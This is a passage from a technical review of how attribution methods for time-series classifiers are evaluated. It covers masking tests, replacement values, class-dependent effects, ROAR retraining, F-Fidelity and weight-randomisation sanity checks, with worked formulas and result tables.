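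Occlusion has the best score of all five methods when the replacement value is the local mean and the worst when it is Gaussian noise. The network, signals and attribution scores are the same in both rows. A researcher who used only the local mean would recommend occlusion for this network, while one who used only Gaussian noise would conclude that it ranks the time steps backwards.

The score may be negative because noise does little harm where a signal is already irregular but creates a new pattern where it was flat. If occlusion ranked the flat parts as least important, replacing them with noise could change the prediction more than replacing the parts that mattered. This is a guess, as Baer and colleagues did not test it.

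Choosing one replacement for each dataset is also not enough, because the replacement that gives the higher score can depend on the model. On Wafer, occlusion scored 0.329 for ResNet with the local mean and 0.138 with zero. For InceptionTime, it scored 0.058 with the local mean and 0.278 with zero.

### A penalty for differences between classes

When Baer and colleagues separated the scores by class, they found that many good averages came almost entirely from one class. They call this a class-dependent perturbation effect. To measure it, they subtract a penalty from the mean degradation score:

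DS_c = mean DS − αΔ

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the penalty, and Δ measures how far the classes differ. For two classes with average scores DS₀ and DS₁,

Δ = ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

Each class score lies between −1 and 1, so the two can differ by at most 2, and halving the difference keeps Δ between 0 and 1. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the mean is 0.5, which looks moderately good. With α = 1, the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

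That result is no coincidence. With equally many signals in each class, the mean is ½(DS₀ + DS₁), and with α = 1

DS_c = ½(DS₀ + DS₁) − ½ |DS₁ − DS₀| = min(DS₀, DS₁)

The adjusted score is simply the score of the worse class. Because Baer and colleagues sampled 300 signals from each class and set α to 1, both class scores can be worked out from their published figures: one is DS_c and the other is twice the mean minus DS_c. These are the values for InceptionTime on FordA with zero as the replacement:

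| Attribution method | Mean DS | DS_c (lower class score) | Higher class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| GradSHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.298 |
| Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |

Occlusion's score falls from 0.205 to about zero. Every method scores within 0.005 of zero on one of the two classes, however well it does on the other. If it is the same class each time, as it seems to be, half of the signals in this test contributed nothing to the comparison of methods.

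Baer and colleagues also report that the replacements with the highest average scores often have the largest differences between classes. Much of this follows from how the mean and Δ are calculated. If one class scores zero, both equal half of the other class's score, so they rise together. A large Δ is therefore no reason to prefer a replacement that produces low scores in both classes.

DS_c is useful as a warning but poor for choosing between attribution methods. Four of the five methods in the table have adjusted scores between −0.001 and 0.001, too close together to rank. The penalty also counts against the attribution even when the replacement, or the class itself, causes the lack of response.

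With more than two classes, Δ is half the average score difference over all pairs of classes, which weakens the warning. Suppose six of seven classes score 0.5 and the seventh scores 0. The mean is 0.429, the penalty is only 0.071, and the adjusted score is 0.357, even though the test failed completely for one class. Baer and colleagues say this averaging may understate the effect on ElectricDevices.

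Sampling equal numbers from each class also matters. For ResNet on Wafer with the local mean, occlusion's two class scores are 0.038 and 0.620. One class makes up 89% of the Wafer test set, so an average over the whole test set would be about 0.56 if that class has the higher score and about 0.10 if the rare class does.

### Why a class may not respond

Baer and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes. If a network associates zeros with class A, replacing the important part of a class A signal with zeros may leave the prediction unchanged or strengthen it, even though the attribution identified that part correctly.

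Their experiments with constants support this. They replaced time steps with nine fixed values from −2 to 2 and calculated DS_c for each. For occlusion with InceptionTime on Wafer, DS_c was −0.423 with a constant of −1.5 and 0.056 with a constant of 1. On FordA and FordB, 0.5 often worked best, and negative constants mostly gave negative adjusted scores. If the networks responded only to the loss of the original values, positive and negative constants would not give such different scores.

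Masking can also fail to lower a class's probability because the network recognises the class by the absence of a pattern. For example, a network that monitors engines may detect a particular rattle and classify every recording without it as normal. Masking a normal recording with zeros, a mean or most kinds of noise does not create a rattle, so the probability of "normal" stays high in both masking orders and the degradation score is about zero. This can happen even if the network does not associate zero with any class. A better attribution would not raise the score, because the recording contains no evidence that the tester could remove.

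If the replacement value decides which class survives, very high and very low values should sometimes favour different classes, whereas a default class should survive both. In Schlegel and Keim's FordA results, replacing single time steps with the dataset's highest value and with its lowest value changed almost exactly the same number of labels, 1,743 or 1,744 for every method except occlusion. If the other class had changed instead, the number would have been nearer 1,858. Baer and colleagues also found that, for occlusion with InceptionTime on FordB, class 0 scored close to zero with all six replacements in their main comparison, while class 1's scores varied widely. Both results suggest that one class is the default whatever the replacement value. Schlegel and Keim similarly suspected that their FordB network had learned a certain range of values for one class and assigned everything else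 to the other.

However, the default class was still vulnerable to some replacements, since long stretches of zeros changed up to 95% of the labels on FordB. Both mechanisms probably contribute, to degrees that vary between datasets and networks.

A degradation score near zero is ambiguous because it can arise in two ways. Both masking curves may stay flat, as expected for a class the network recognises by the absence of a feature, or both may collapse at the same rate because the replacement value disrupts the network wherever it is inserted. To tell which happened, the tester has to look at the curves for each class separately.

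Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results by class and testing individual signals with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. If the network recognises a class by the absence of a pattern, pushing the prediction away from that class means inserting the pattern. This can show whether the network reacts to the pattern, but it provides little evidence about which of the original values mattered. Class differences can persist even when the correct positions are known. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found them in synthetic signals with planted features.

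### Pooling replacements and classifiers

If no single replacement value can be trusted, one remedy is to average the results over several. *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) develops this idea into a framework called AMEE, which also averages over several classifiers.

AMEE starts with up to five classifiers of different kinds, called referees. One is a ResNet, another compares each signal with its nearest neighbour in the training data, and the other three use large sets of simple filters or counts of short recurring patterns. AMEE drops any referee that isn't accurate enough. The tester overwrites the 10% of time steps that an attribution ranks highest, then 20%, and so on up to the whole signal, and records each referee's accuracy after each overwrite. The raw result is the area under this accuracy curve, and a small area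 means the attribution found time steps that the referee's accuracy depends on.

The framework uses four replacements. Two are the mean of the entire dataset and Gaussian noise with the dataset's mean and spread. The other two are also a mean and noise, but they are calculated only from the values of all the signals at the time step being replaced. Nguyen and colleagues call these two "local", but they differ from the local mean described above, which averages neighbouring time steps.

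Areas from different referees and replacements are not comparable, so AMEE rescales them. Within each pair of referee and replacement, the smallest area becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. AMEE then averages these values for each attribution method, rescales the averages to the range 0 to 1, and subtracts each result from 1 to get the method's Explanation Power, where 1 is best.

Pooling helped on a difficult synthetic dataset in which the class depended on a planted feature covering 10% of the signal. Nguyen and colleagues included a map that marked exactly the right region. This perfect map ranked sixth with only one of the two "local" replacements and first with all four replacements. Across ten synthetic datasets, it ranked first in nine, and random scores always ranked last.

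Agreement was weaker between these extremes. On the same difficult dataset, GradSHAP had an Explanation Power of 0.73 but scored 0.21 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the planted region, no better than random scores. The overlap measure depends on the threshold between high and low scores, so it may understate GradSHAP's performance, but a user who saw only the 0.73 would not suspect a problem.

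The rescaling also discards the size of the differences between methods. Suppose three attribution methods have areas of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 under one replacement and 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 under another. Both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the two replacements count equally, even though the small differences under the first may be mostly chance. The final scores also only compare the methods with one another. On TwoLeadECG, a dataset of heartbeats, random scores had an Explanation Power of 0.39, ahead of GradSHAP at 0.17 and Integrated Gradients at 0.18.

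Using several classifiers also changes what the test measures. Nguyen and colleagues applied AMEE to sensor recordings of people jumping, using five classifiers with accuracies between 0.92 and 0.97. With the ResNet alone, random scores ranked above every real attribution method. When the results from all five classifiers were pooled, the rating for random scores fell to 0.24, and the best methods highlighted the parts of the jump that experts considered decisive. *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), a doctoral thesis that develops AMEE further, reports two more case studies in which experts confirmed the highlighted segments.

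The pooled result is an improvement for locating the class information in a jump. It is less clear that it should override the ResNet's own result when the question is what the ResNet used, because the other classifiers may depend on different parts of the signal and expert agreement is evidence only of plausibility.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Whether averaging over replacements removes their bias depends on whether they share it. Let q be the score that an attribution deserves on some class, b an error common to all P replacements, and eₚ the additional error of replacement p. The average score is then

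q + b + (1/P) Σ eₚ

Adding replacements whose errors are unrelated shrinks the last term but does not change the shared error b.

In Baer and colleagues' FordB results for occlusion with InceptionTime, averaging the degradation scores over the six replacements gives 0.011 for class 0 and 0.139 for class 1. Averaging removes the dependence on a single replacement, but the score still comes almost entirely from class 1, because class 0 barely responded to any of the six.

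AMEE's four replacements may share this kind of error because each is either a mean or noise around a mean. They can erase a pattern but are unlikely to create the one that distinguishes another class. Additional referees may not help much, because classifiers trained on the same data can all learn that faulty engines rattle and normal ones do not. AMEE also measures overall accuracy, so if half of the signals belong to a default class and are still classified correctly after masking, accuracy stays at 50% or more. The final score does not show which class the correct predictions came from.

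A more useful pool would include replacements that fail in different ways and, for each class, at least one that can change the prediction. The tester can check this last condition only by averaging the results separately for each class.

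## Keeping masked signals familiar to the network

When masking lowers the output, the cause may be that the masked signal is unlike any in the training data, rather than that evidence was lost. This is the distribution-shift objection to masking tests. Choosing the replacement value carefully reduces the problem but does not remove it, so several researchers have changed the network to make masked signals familiar to it.

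### Retraining on masked data

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of the effect on photographs. An image network correctly classified 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently held most of the information, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

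Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), follows from this result. The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, overwrites the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each, trains a new network on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The tester repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five training runs each time. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution.

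Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods and variants on three image collections, with a random ranking and a simple edge filter as controls. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than the random ranking. Two variants did much better. One averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients over such copies.

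### What the retrained network measures

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, while the attribution explains the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. Turbé and colleagues object that two networks can be expected to work alike only if their training data come from the same distribution, and masking changes that distribution. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution baselines for images, treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset rather than those of a particular model.

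ROAR can rate a feature as unimportant even though the original network relied on it, if another feature carries the same information. Suppose that leads A and B of an ECG show the same abnormality, that either lead alone allows 95% accuracy, and that the trained network uses only lead A. A faithful attribution gives lead A all the credit, and overwriting lead A reduces the original network to guessing. But ROAR also overwrites lead A in the training data and trains a new network, which learns to use lead B. Because the new network again reaches 95%, ROAR rates lead A as unimportant.

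Hooker and colleagues recognize that accuracy may hold until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone, so they advise measuring at several levels of masking and looking for a sudden drop. This does not help the faithful attribution here, because it gives lead B a score of zero. Lead B is therefore masked along with the irrelevant inputs, and the drop may come very late. An attribution that wrongly split the credit between the two leads would score better, because both leads would be masked early.

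A similar difficulty affects the artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues check ROAR. Each example has 16 inputs,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of the vector a are non-zero, so only four inputs carry information about z. The disturbance η enters all 16 through the vector d, and ε is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues masked the 12 uninformative inputs first, which they treat as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative inputs began to disappear. They conclude that the test without retraining had mistaken a bad ranking for a good one.

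However, the linear model did use those 12 inputs. With enough data, its weight on input i is proportional to

aᵢ − dᵢ(a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01)

For an uninformative input, aᵢ is zero, but the second term generally is not. The model uses these inputs to estimate η and subtract it from the four informative inputs, which makes them what Haufe and colleagues call suppressors. Accuracy falls early because overwriting them removes something the model relies on. A retrained model does not need them because it can cancel η by comparing the four informative inputs with one another. ROAR therefore correctly identifies where the class information lies but misidentifies what the first model used.

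*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions. If this bias also applies to signals, smoothing an attribution could improve its ROAR score without making it more faithful.

### Retraining on the important steps alone

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, reversed the masking. TimeSliver is a network designed so that attributions can be computed from its internal representation, and they compared these attributions with those of other methods. They kept only the highest-ranked u% of the time steps, set the rest to zero in both training and test data, retrained, and recorded the accuracy e(u). Their measure is the area under this curve:

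I(U) = ∫₀ᵁ e(u) du

With u in percent, perfect accuracy throughout would give I(20) = 20. The best steps are kept instead of deleted because the class information in a time series is often spread over many steps. In the two-lead example, the faithful attribution now does well because a network trained on lead A alone is accurate, but an attribution that wrongly gives all the credit to lead B also does well.

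| Attribution | I(20), EEG sleep stages | I(20), FordA engines | I(20), animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.33 | 8.89 | 9.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.24 | 14.76 | 8.34 |
| TimeX++ | 11.84 | 13.83 | 11.20 |
| TimeSliver | 14.52 | 14.99 | 11.35 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than random scores on the sounds but much better on the EEG and engine data. TimeSliver's lead over the next-best method is small, and on the EEG data it is about the size of the standard deviations, 0.15 and 0.29.

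These figures also mix several networks. Pandey and colleagues averaged accuracy over four retrained architectures, although most of the attributions explained a convolutional network and TimeSliver's explained TimeSliver itself. The average shows how useful the selected time steps are to classifiers in general, which is different from showing which time steps one network used.

Retraining also causes a problem that *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) calls information leakage, crediting the idea to earlier work by Rong and colleagues. If an attribution always marks the beginning of the signal for one class and the end for the other, a retrained network can infer the class from the position of the zeros, whatever the remaining values are. Leakage makes a good attribution look bad in ROAR, because accuracy stays high after the important values are removed, but it raises the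 score in the TimeSliver test.

Leakage might explain an odd result in the EEG data. Accuracy dropped sharply when Pandey and colleagues went from partly masked signals to complete ones, and they conclude that some segments count against the correct class. Some separate evidence supports this. Without retraining, masking the 2% of steps that TimeSliver scored as most negative raised the output for the predicted class by 0.26 on average, though with a standard deviation of 0.22. But leakage would produce the same drop in accuracy, because complete signals have no masked positions to hint at the class. Retraining on the masks alone, with every kept value set to one, would show how much those positions reveal about the class.

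### Noise blocks during training

Turbé and colleagues avoid retraining by changing how they first train the network. In every training batch, they replace a fraction of the signal values with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which matches their normalised signals. They draw the fraction uniformly between 0 and 0.8 and insert the noise in blocks of random length, from 1 to 7 time steps. They based both ranges on attributions for their datasets, in which positive scores rarely covered more than 80% of a signal. The tester later masks signals with the same kind of noise and tests the same network that the attribution explains.

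The tester masks only values with positive scores. For each k from 0.05 to 1, the tester replaces every value whose score is at or above the (1 − k) quantile of the positive scores. If 300 of 1,000 values have positive scores, k = 0.05 masks the top 15. The normalised score drop is

S̃ = (S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X)

where S is the probability of the class, X the original signal and X̄ the masked one. A fall from 0.90 to 0.63 gives 0.30.

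Turbé and colleagues plot this drop against the share of all 1,000 values masked. The curve in the example ends at 0.3, when no positive scores remain, so they extend it horizontally to 1 and take the area underneath. If the final drop is 0.8, the extension adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the area. For an attribution that needed 600 positive scores to reach the same drop, the extension would add 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Compact attributions therefore score higher, as Turbé and colleagues intended.

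A second curve starts with the lowest positive scores, and its area should be small. The combined measure is

F1 = A_top (1 − A_bottom) / (A_top + 1 − A_bottom)

Turbé and colleagues describe this score as a harmonic mean, but the printed formula lacks the 2 that a harmonic mean has in its numerator, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. The best value in their study, 0.303, is therefore better than it looks. The printed rule for the bottom curve also differs from the text, because it would also replace every value with a zero or negative attribution score. Anyone repeating the test should check the published code.

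### Results for three kinds of network

Turbé and colleagues tested a convolutional network (CNN), a Transformer and a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the signal in both directions. In one of their datasets, which is synthetic, each signal has six channels of 500 time steps, and every channel contains a slow sine wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a faster sine wave lasting 100 steps, with frequencies f₁ and f₂ between 10 and 50. The other four may contain a square wave as a distraction. The class depends on whether f₁ + f₂ is below 60, so a network has to measure frequencies over time and combine two channels.

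Turbé and colleagues applied the masking test here too, rather than scoring attributions by their overlap with the two planted waves, because a network might need only part of the waves or use something outside them. On the Transformer, Shapley value sampling and GradSHAP both reached a top-curve area of 0.943, compared with 0.407 for random scores.

The heart data consist of 6,877 twelve-lead recordings, of which 1,857 show right bundle branch block. Turbé and colleagues removed noise, cut out the heartbeats and averaged them, leaving one beat of 0.9 seconds per lead. The averaging happens to remove one obstacle to masking tests, since the network can no longer find the same evidence in ten successive beats. It can still find it in several leads. Test accuracy was 0.939 for the Bi-LSTM, 0.958 for the CNN and 0.957 for the Transformer. These are the areas under the top curve:

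| Attribution method | Bi-LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradShap | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| DeepLift | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelShap | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

KernelShap did no better than random scores on the Transformer and worse than random on the CNN. Estimation error is a likely cause, because KernelShap's regression has thousands of unknowns (twelve leads of about 450 values each).

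Shapley value sampling came first on two of the networks, but on the CNN it was third, well behind DeepLiftShap, which was near the bottom on the Bi-LSTM. Turbé and colleagues name Shapley value sampling the best method overall and note the CNN exception. These results support choosing an attribution method for each network more than they support a general ranking. The raw areas are hard to compare across networks because random masking alone lowers the Transformer's output about three times as much as the CNN's.

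### Rankings and shares

The methods in this study are meant to measure how much each time step contributes to the output, as well as rank the steps. If the scores sum to 1, a time step with a score of 0.1 should account for a tenth of the output. To test this, Turbé and colleagues divide the sum of the masked values' positive scores by the sum of all positive scores, and call this share the time information content (TIC). They then divide the fall in output from masking those values by the fall from masking every value with a positive score. If contributions add up, the two shares are equal, and plotting the second against the first gives a straight diagonal. A curve above the diagonal means that the attribution underestimated the effect of the masked values.

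None of the six methods followed the diagonal. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work as a ranking, so a time step scored 0.1 matters more than one scored 0.05 but need not account for 10% of the prediction.

The practical warning is sound, but a failure on this test does not show that the scores are wrong. Exact Shapley values also miss the diagonal for the function max(x₁, x₂) discussed earlier, because masking one of two equal inputs removes half of the total score but leaves the output unchanged. In addition, Turbé and colleagues computed most of the attributions relative to the average signal but masked inputs with noise, and these two replacements need not change the output by the same amount.

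### Is the shift gone?

Training with noise makes the noise values familiar to the network, but it may not make their positions familiar. Turbé and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that it keeps the distribution the same in training and testing, so that a fall in the output can only reflect lost information. For example, an attribution for a heartbeat might mark 50 consecutive steps around the main spike in one lead, which is less than 1% of all values. To produce the same mask in training, at least eight random blocks of at most seven steps would have to land side by side, with almost no noise elsewhere, so the network will hardly ever have trained on such a signal.

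Leakage is less of a concern than in ROAR, because the network never trains on masks that an attribution selected, so it cannot learn which mask shapes go with which class. The outline of a mask may still contain information, since a mask that exactly covers a widened spike is as wide as the spike. The network could use that width, although nothing in the training encourages it to.

Which values are masked matters even when the masked signal looks ordinary. About 27% of the heart recordings show the condition, so a well-calibrated network with no evidence left should predict it with a probability of about 0.27. Its score could then drop by at most 0.73 for recordings with the condition and 0.27 for the rest, or 0.39 on average if each class is weighted by its frequency. Shapley value sampling reached a drop of 0.619 on the Transformer, so masking seems to have shifted many outputs well beyond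 what removing all evidence would.

One likely reason is that the tester masks values that support the prediction and keeps those that oppose it. The network was trained with noise in random places, so it responds as if the gaps were random and the remaining evidence were representative. The drop then reflects both the loss of evidence and the bias in what remains. The two classes also have different ceilings, which is another reason to report their results separately.

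Finally, training with noise produces a different network. If up to 80% of the values may be missing, the network has to learn to use whatever evidence is left, and it may rely on more leads than a normally trained one would. The test is valid for the noise-trained network, but a hospital that uses a network trained without noise cannot assume the result applies to its own.

### Masking without noise training

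Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, left out the noise training because requiring it rules out networks that are already trained. They added two irrelevant channels to the synthetic dataset of Turbé and colleagues and tested four classifiers: ResNet; dResNet, a variant that rearranges the channels; ConvTran, a Transformer; and MiniRocket, which uses many fixed filters. When they masked with the original noise, the attribution methods scored almost the same. As they masked more of the signals, every classifier assigned every signal to the same class. This is good evidence that noise training, despite its limits, had removed much of the shift in the original study.

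To address this, they use six replacements (zero, two means and three kinds of noise) and drop any for which the attribution's top-curve area is less than 15% above that of random scores. On the synthetic data, this removed all three kinds of noise. With the remaining three replacements, occlusion scored 0.607 on ResNet, compared with 0.321 for random scores. The filter is circular in the same way as the weighting by Šimić and colleagues, because it keeps a replacement only if attributions do well with it.

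Serramazza and colleagues also compared the attributions with the positions of the planted waves, using the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. dCAM, a method designed for convolutional networks, matched the positions best by far, with an AUROC of 0.914 on dResNet. But its top-curve area was 0.393, almost the same as the 0.391 for random scores, so anyone who used the top curve alone would have dismissed it. On that network, dCAM also had the highest combined F1 score, which includes the bottom curve.

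Their other change is to give one score to each chunk of a channel. They divided each channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 chunks and averaged the results. Shapley value sampling on ResNet then took 32 seconds instead of 27 minutes, and its average precision against the planted positions rose from 0.175 to 0.544, compared with 0.052 for random scores. Fewer inputs make Shapley values much easier to estimate. Part of the gain in precision may be specific to this dataset, though, because the planted waves are unbroken stretches of 100 steps, which suit a map made of blocks.

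On real recordings of people doing a shoulder press, the replacement value still influenced which method ranked best. For ConvTran, a different method ranked best with each of three replacements. Serramazza and colleagues regard the choice of replacement as an open problem that averaging only mitigates.

They also used attributions to choose 8 of the 50 channels in these recordings and retrained on those alone. ResNet's accuracy rose from 0.615 to 0.746. It reached 0.771 with channels chosen by experts and 0.650 with 14 channels chosen by a method that does not use attributions. Choosing channels this way is useful for shrinking a dataset, but the attributions came from ConvTran, so ResNet's gain is weak evidence of whether they are faithful.

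On the heart data, a linear classifier that ignores the order of the values reached 0.949, while the four time-series classifiers reached between 0.931 and 0.967. Serramazza and colleagues consider the task too easy for comparing attribution methods for time series. The averaged beats are all aligned on the main spike, which probably explains why fixed weights are enough. An easy task can still be useful for validation because, once a baseline is fixed, a linear model's contributions can be calculated exactly. (Serramazza and colleagues print the dataset's class counts the other way round, with 5,020 recordings showing the condition.)

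### Fine-tuning and partial removal

Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity test is a compromise between retraining the network and using it unchanged. The tester briefly fine-tunes a copy of the trained network on signals with random values removed, up to a fraction β of the input. These masks don't depend on any attribution, so they cannot leak the class, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every method.

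During the test, the tester removes a random selection of the s highest-ranked values. The number removed is the smaller of αs and βN, where N is the size of the input and α is a chosen fraction. In one dataset of physical activity recordings, each input has 17 sensors and 600 time steps, so N = 10,200. With β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and s = 5,100, the tester would remove 1,020 values instead of 2,550. The cap keeps the amount of masking within the range used in fine-tuning, and the random selection obscures the attribution's shape. The tester then measures the loss of accuracy. A second run removes values from outside the top s, which should reduce accuracy only slightly.

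Zheng and colleagues also show how the test might reveal the number of important values. While s is below that number, increasing s removes more important values, so the loss grows. Once s exceeds that number and the cap applies, the same number of removals is spread over more and more unimportant values, so the loss shrinks. The turning point indicates the number of important values. The proof assumes that the values fall into distinct tiers of influence and that the attribution ranks them correctly, but whether the ranking is correct is usually what a tester wants to find out.

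F-Fidelity was checked by adding increasing amounts of random noise to attributions from Integrated Gradients. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. On the activity data, F-Fidelity, ROAR and ordinary masking all ranked them perfectly when averaged over every value of s. On Boiler, a set of machine-fault recordings, all three were nearly perfect when removing important values. When they removed unimportant values, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.22 for ordinary masking, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. For one attribution method on photographs, ROAR ranked the noisy versions in almost the reverse of the correct order.

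These results show that F-Fidelity detects random damage to an attribution better than the older tests. Ranking two different methods, such as occlusion and Integrated Gradients, is harder because their errors are systematic and nobody knows the correct order. The fine-tuned copy is still a different network from the one being explained, though probably more similar to it than one trained from scratch. Partial removal also makes redundancy harder to detect, because the tester may never remove every copy of the same evidence.

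## Tests by randomisation, repetition and comparison between methods

Randomisation tests, repetition tests and comparisons between methods change the signal little or not at all, so they avoid the problem of choosing a replacement value. Each test compares two attributions. None measures faithfulness directly, and several can give a good score to an attribution that does not depend on the network.

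### Replacing the learned weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an attribution that stays the same when the weights change cannot explain what the network learned. For the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test and applied it to image networks.

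The tester computes an attribution for the trained network, replaces the output layer's weights with random ones, and recomputes the attribution for the same input. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. In a variant, the tester randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained. After each step, the tester measures how similar the new attribution is to the original, for example with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A method passes if the similarity drops to near zero.

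Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which computes its scores from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no neural network. Guided GradCAM, the product of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM, also failed.

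### Keeping or dropping the sign

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The rank correlation stayed high when they used absolute scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The same happened with the gradient multiplied by the input.

Both methods multiply a gradient by the input value (or its difference from a baseline), so large input values tend to get large scores whatever the weights are. Suppose four points in a heartbeat have the values 0.1, 0.5, 3 and 1. A trained network has gradients of 2, 1, 0.8 and −0.9 at these points, and a random one has −1, −0.6, −0.9 and 0.7. Multiplying gives scores of 0.2, 0.5, 2.4 and −0.9 for the trained network and −0.1, −0.3, −2.7 and 0.7 for the random one. The two networks rank the points identically by absolute score (a rank correlation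 of 1) but in exactly opposite order by signed score (a rank correlation of −1). Over many points, the signs match about half the time, so the signed correlation averages near zero.

The right measure depends on how people will read the map. If the colours on an ECG show only the size of each score, a cardiologist would see almost the same picture for both networks, so the absolute correlation is the relevant measure. If the colours distinguish support from opposition, the signed correlation is more relevant.

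### Which layers to randomise first

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) explains why even a faithful attribution may stay similar after the top layers are randomised. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which are still trained, and g is the randomised upper layers. If φ does not respond to some part of the input, no choice of g can make the network respond to it. For example, if the first layers of an ECG network filter out slow drift, the drift stays irrelevant however random the later layers are. A faithful attribution has to give the drift low scores both before and after randomisation, which keeps the similarity above zero.

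Skip connections are another reason an explanation may change little after randomisation. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of an image network with skip connections, the class outputs remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and a network that behaves much as it did before should get a similar explanation.

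A method that fails when randomisation starts from the output layer can pass when it starts from the input layer. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) found this for time series in *Time to Focus*, using a convolutional network trained on pen movements from handwriting. When they randomised only the upper layers, the attributions from Guided Backpropagation stayed close to the originals, which counts as a failure, while the rank correlation for the other methods dropped by 0.5 or more. When they randomised only the first layer, no method's attributions resembled the originals, so Guided Backpropagation passed. These results suggest that Guided Backpropagation depends on the patterns that the first layers detect, but hardly on how the later layers turn those patterns into a decision.

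Randomising every layer rules out trained lower layers as the reason attributions stay similar. Some similarity may still be legitimate, because even a random network can respond more to a tall spike than to a flat stretch.

### Why noise passes

The test can also be too lenient. Binder and colleagues prove that a common similarity index for images is close to its minimum when two maps are uncorrelated, so maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible result. The same is true of correlations. Suppose that an attribution method ignores the network and returns one fixed pattern with variance P, plus fresh noise with variance N each time. The expected correlation between its maps before and after randomisation is about

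ρ = P / (P + N)

Without noise, ρ is 1 and the method fails. If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern, ρ is 0.1 and the method would probably pass, although it still ignores the network.

This matters for real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which Binder and colleagues think explains some of the gradient methods' good results on the randomisation test. On photographs, they compared gradient methods with Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output back through the layers. The gradient methods did better when the weights were randomised, but much worse when parts of the image were replaced with a blurred copy. Masking has its own problems, so this conflict does not show which ranking is right, but it does support their conclusion that the randomisation test should not be used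 to rank methods. A method should be rejected if its map is virtually unchanged when the network is fully randomised, but a correlation of 0.05 between the maps before and after randomisation is not better than one of 0.15.

Passing is also weak evidence because the test compares a method only with itself. If someone reversed the sign of every Shapley value, all the evidence for a diagnosis would appear as evidence against it, but the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation would stay the same. The reversed maps would therefore pass whenever the correct ones did. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) presents the degradation of its maps under randomised weights as further validation of their reliability, but the degradation shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

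### Training on shuffled labels

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training data but no better than chance on new data. They compared its attributions with those of a network with the same architecture trained on the correct labels. Attributions that stayed the same could not depend on how the inputs relate to the labels. Plain gradients changed substantially. Integrated Gradients attributions changed mainly in sign, and their maps still showed the outline of the input.

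Mercier and colleagues ran this test on the handwriting data and found rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.2. The correlations for Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient multiplied by the input were about three times those for plain gradients, KernelShap and Dynamask, a method that learns a mask of important values. They therefore rated the last three as more dependent on the labels. This rating may not be justified for KernelShap, because large estimation errors would produce the same low correlations. Its attributions also had little in common with those of the other methods, and in the study by Turbé and colleagues it did no better than random scores on two networks.

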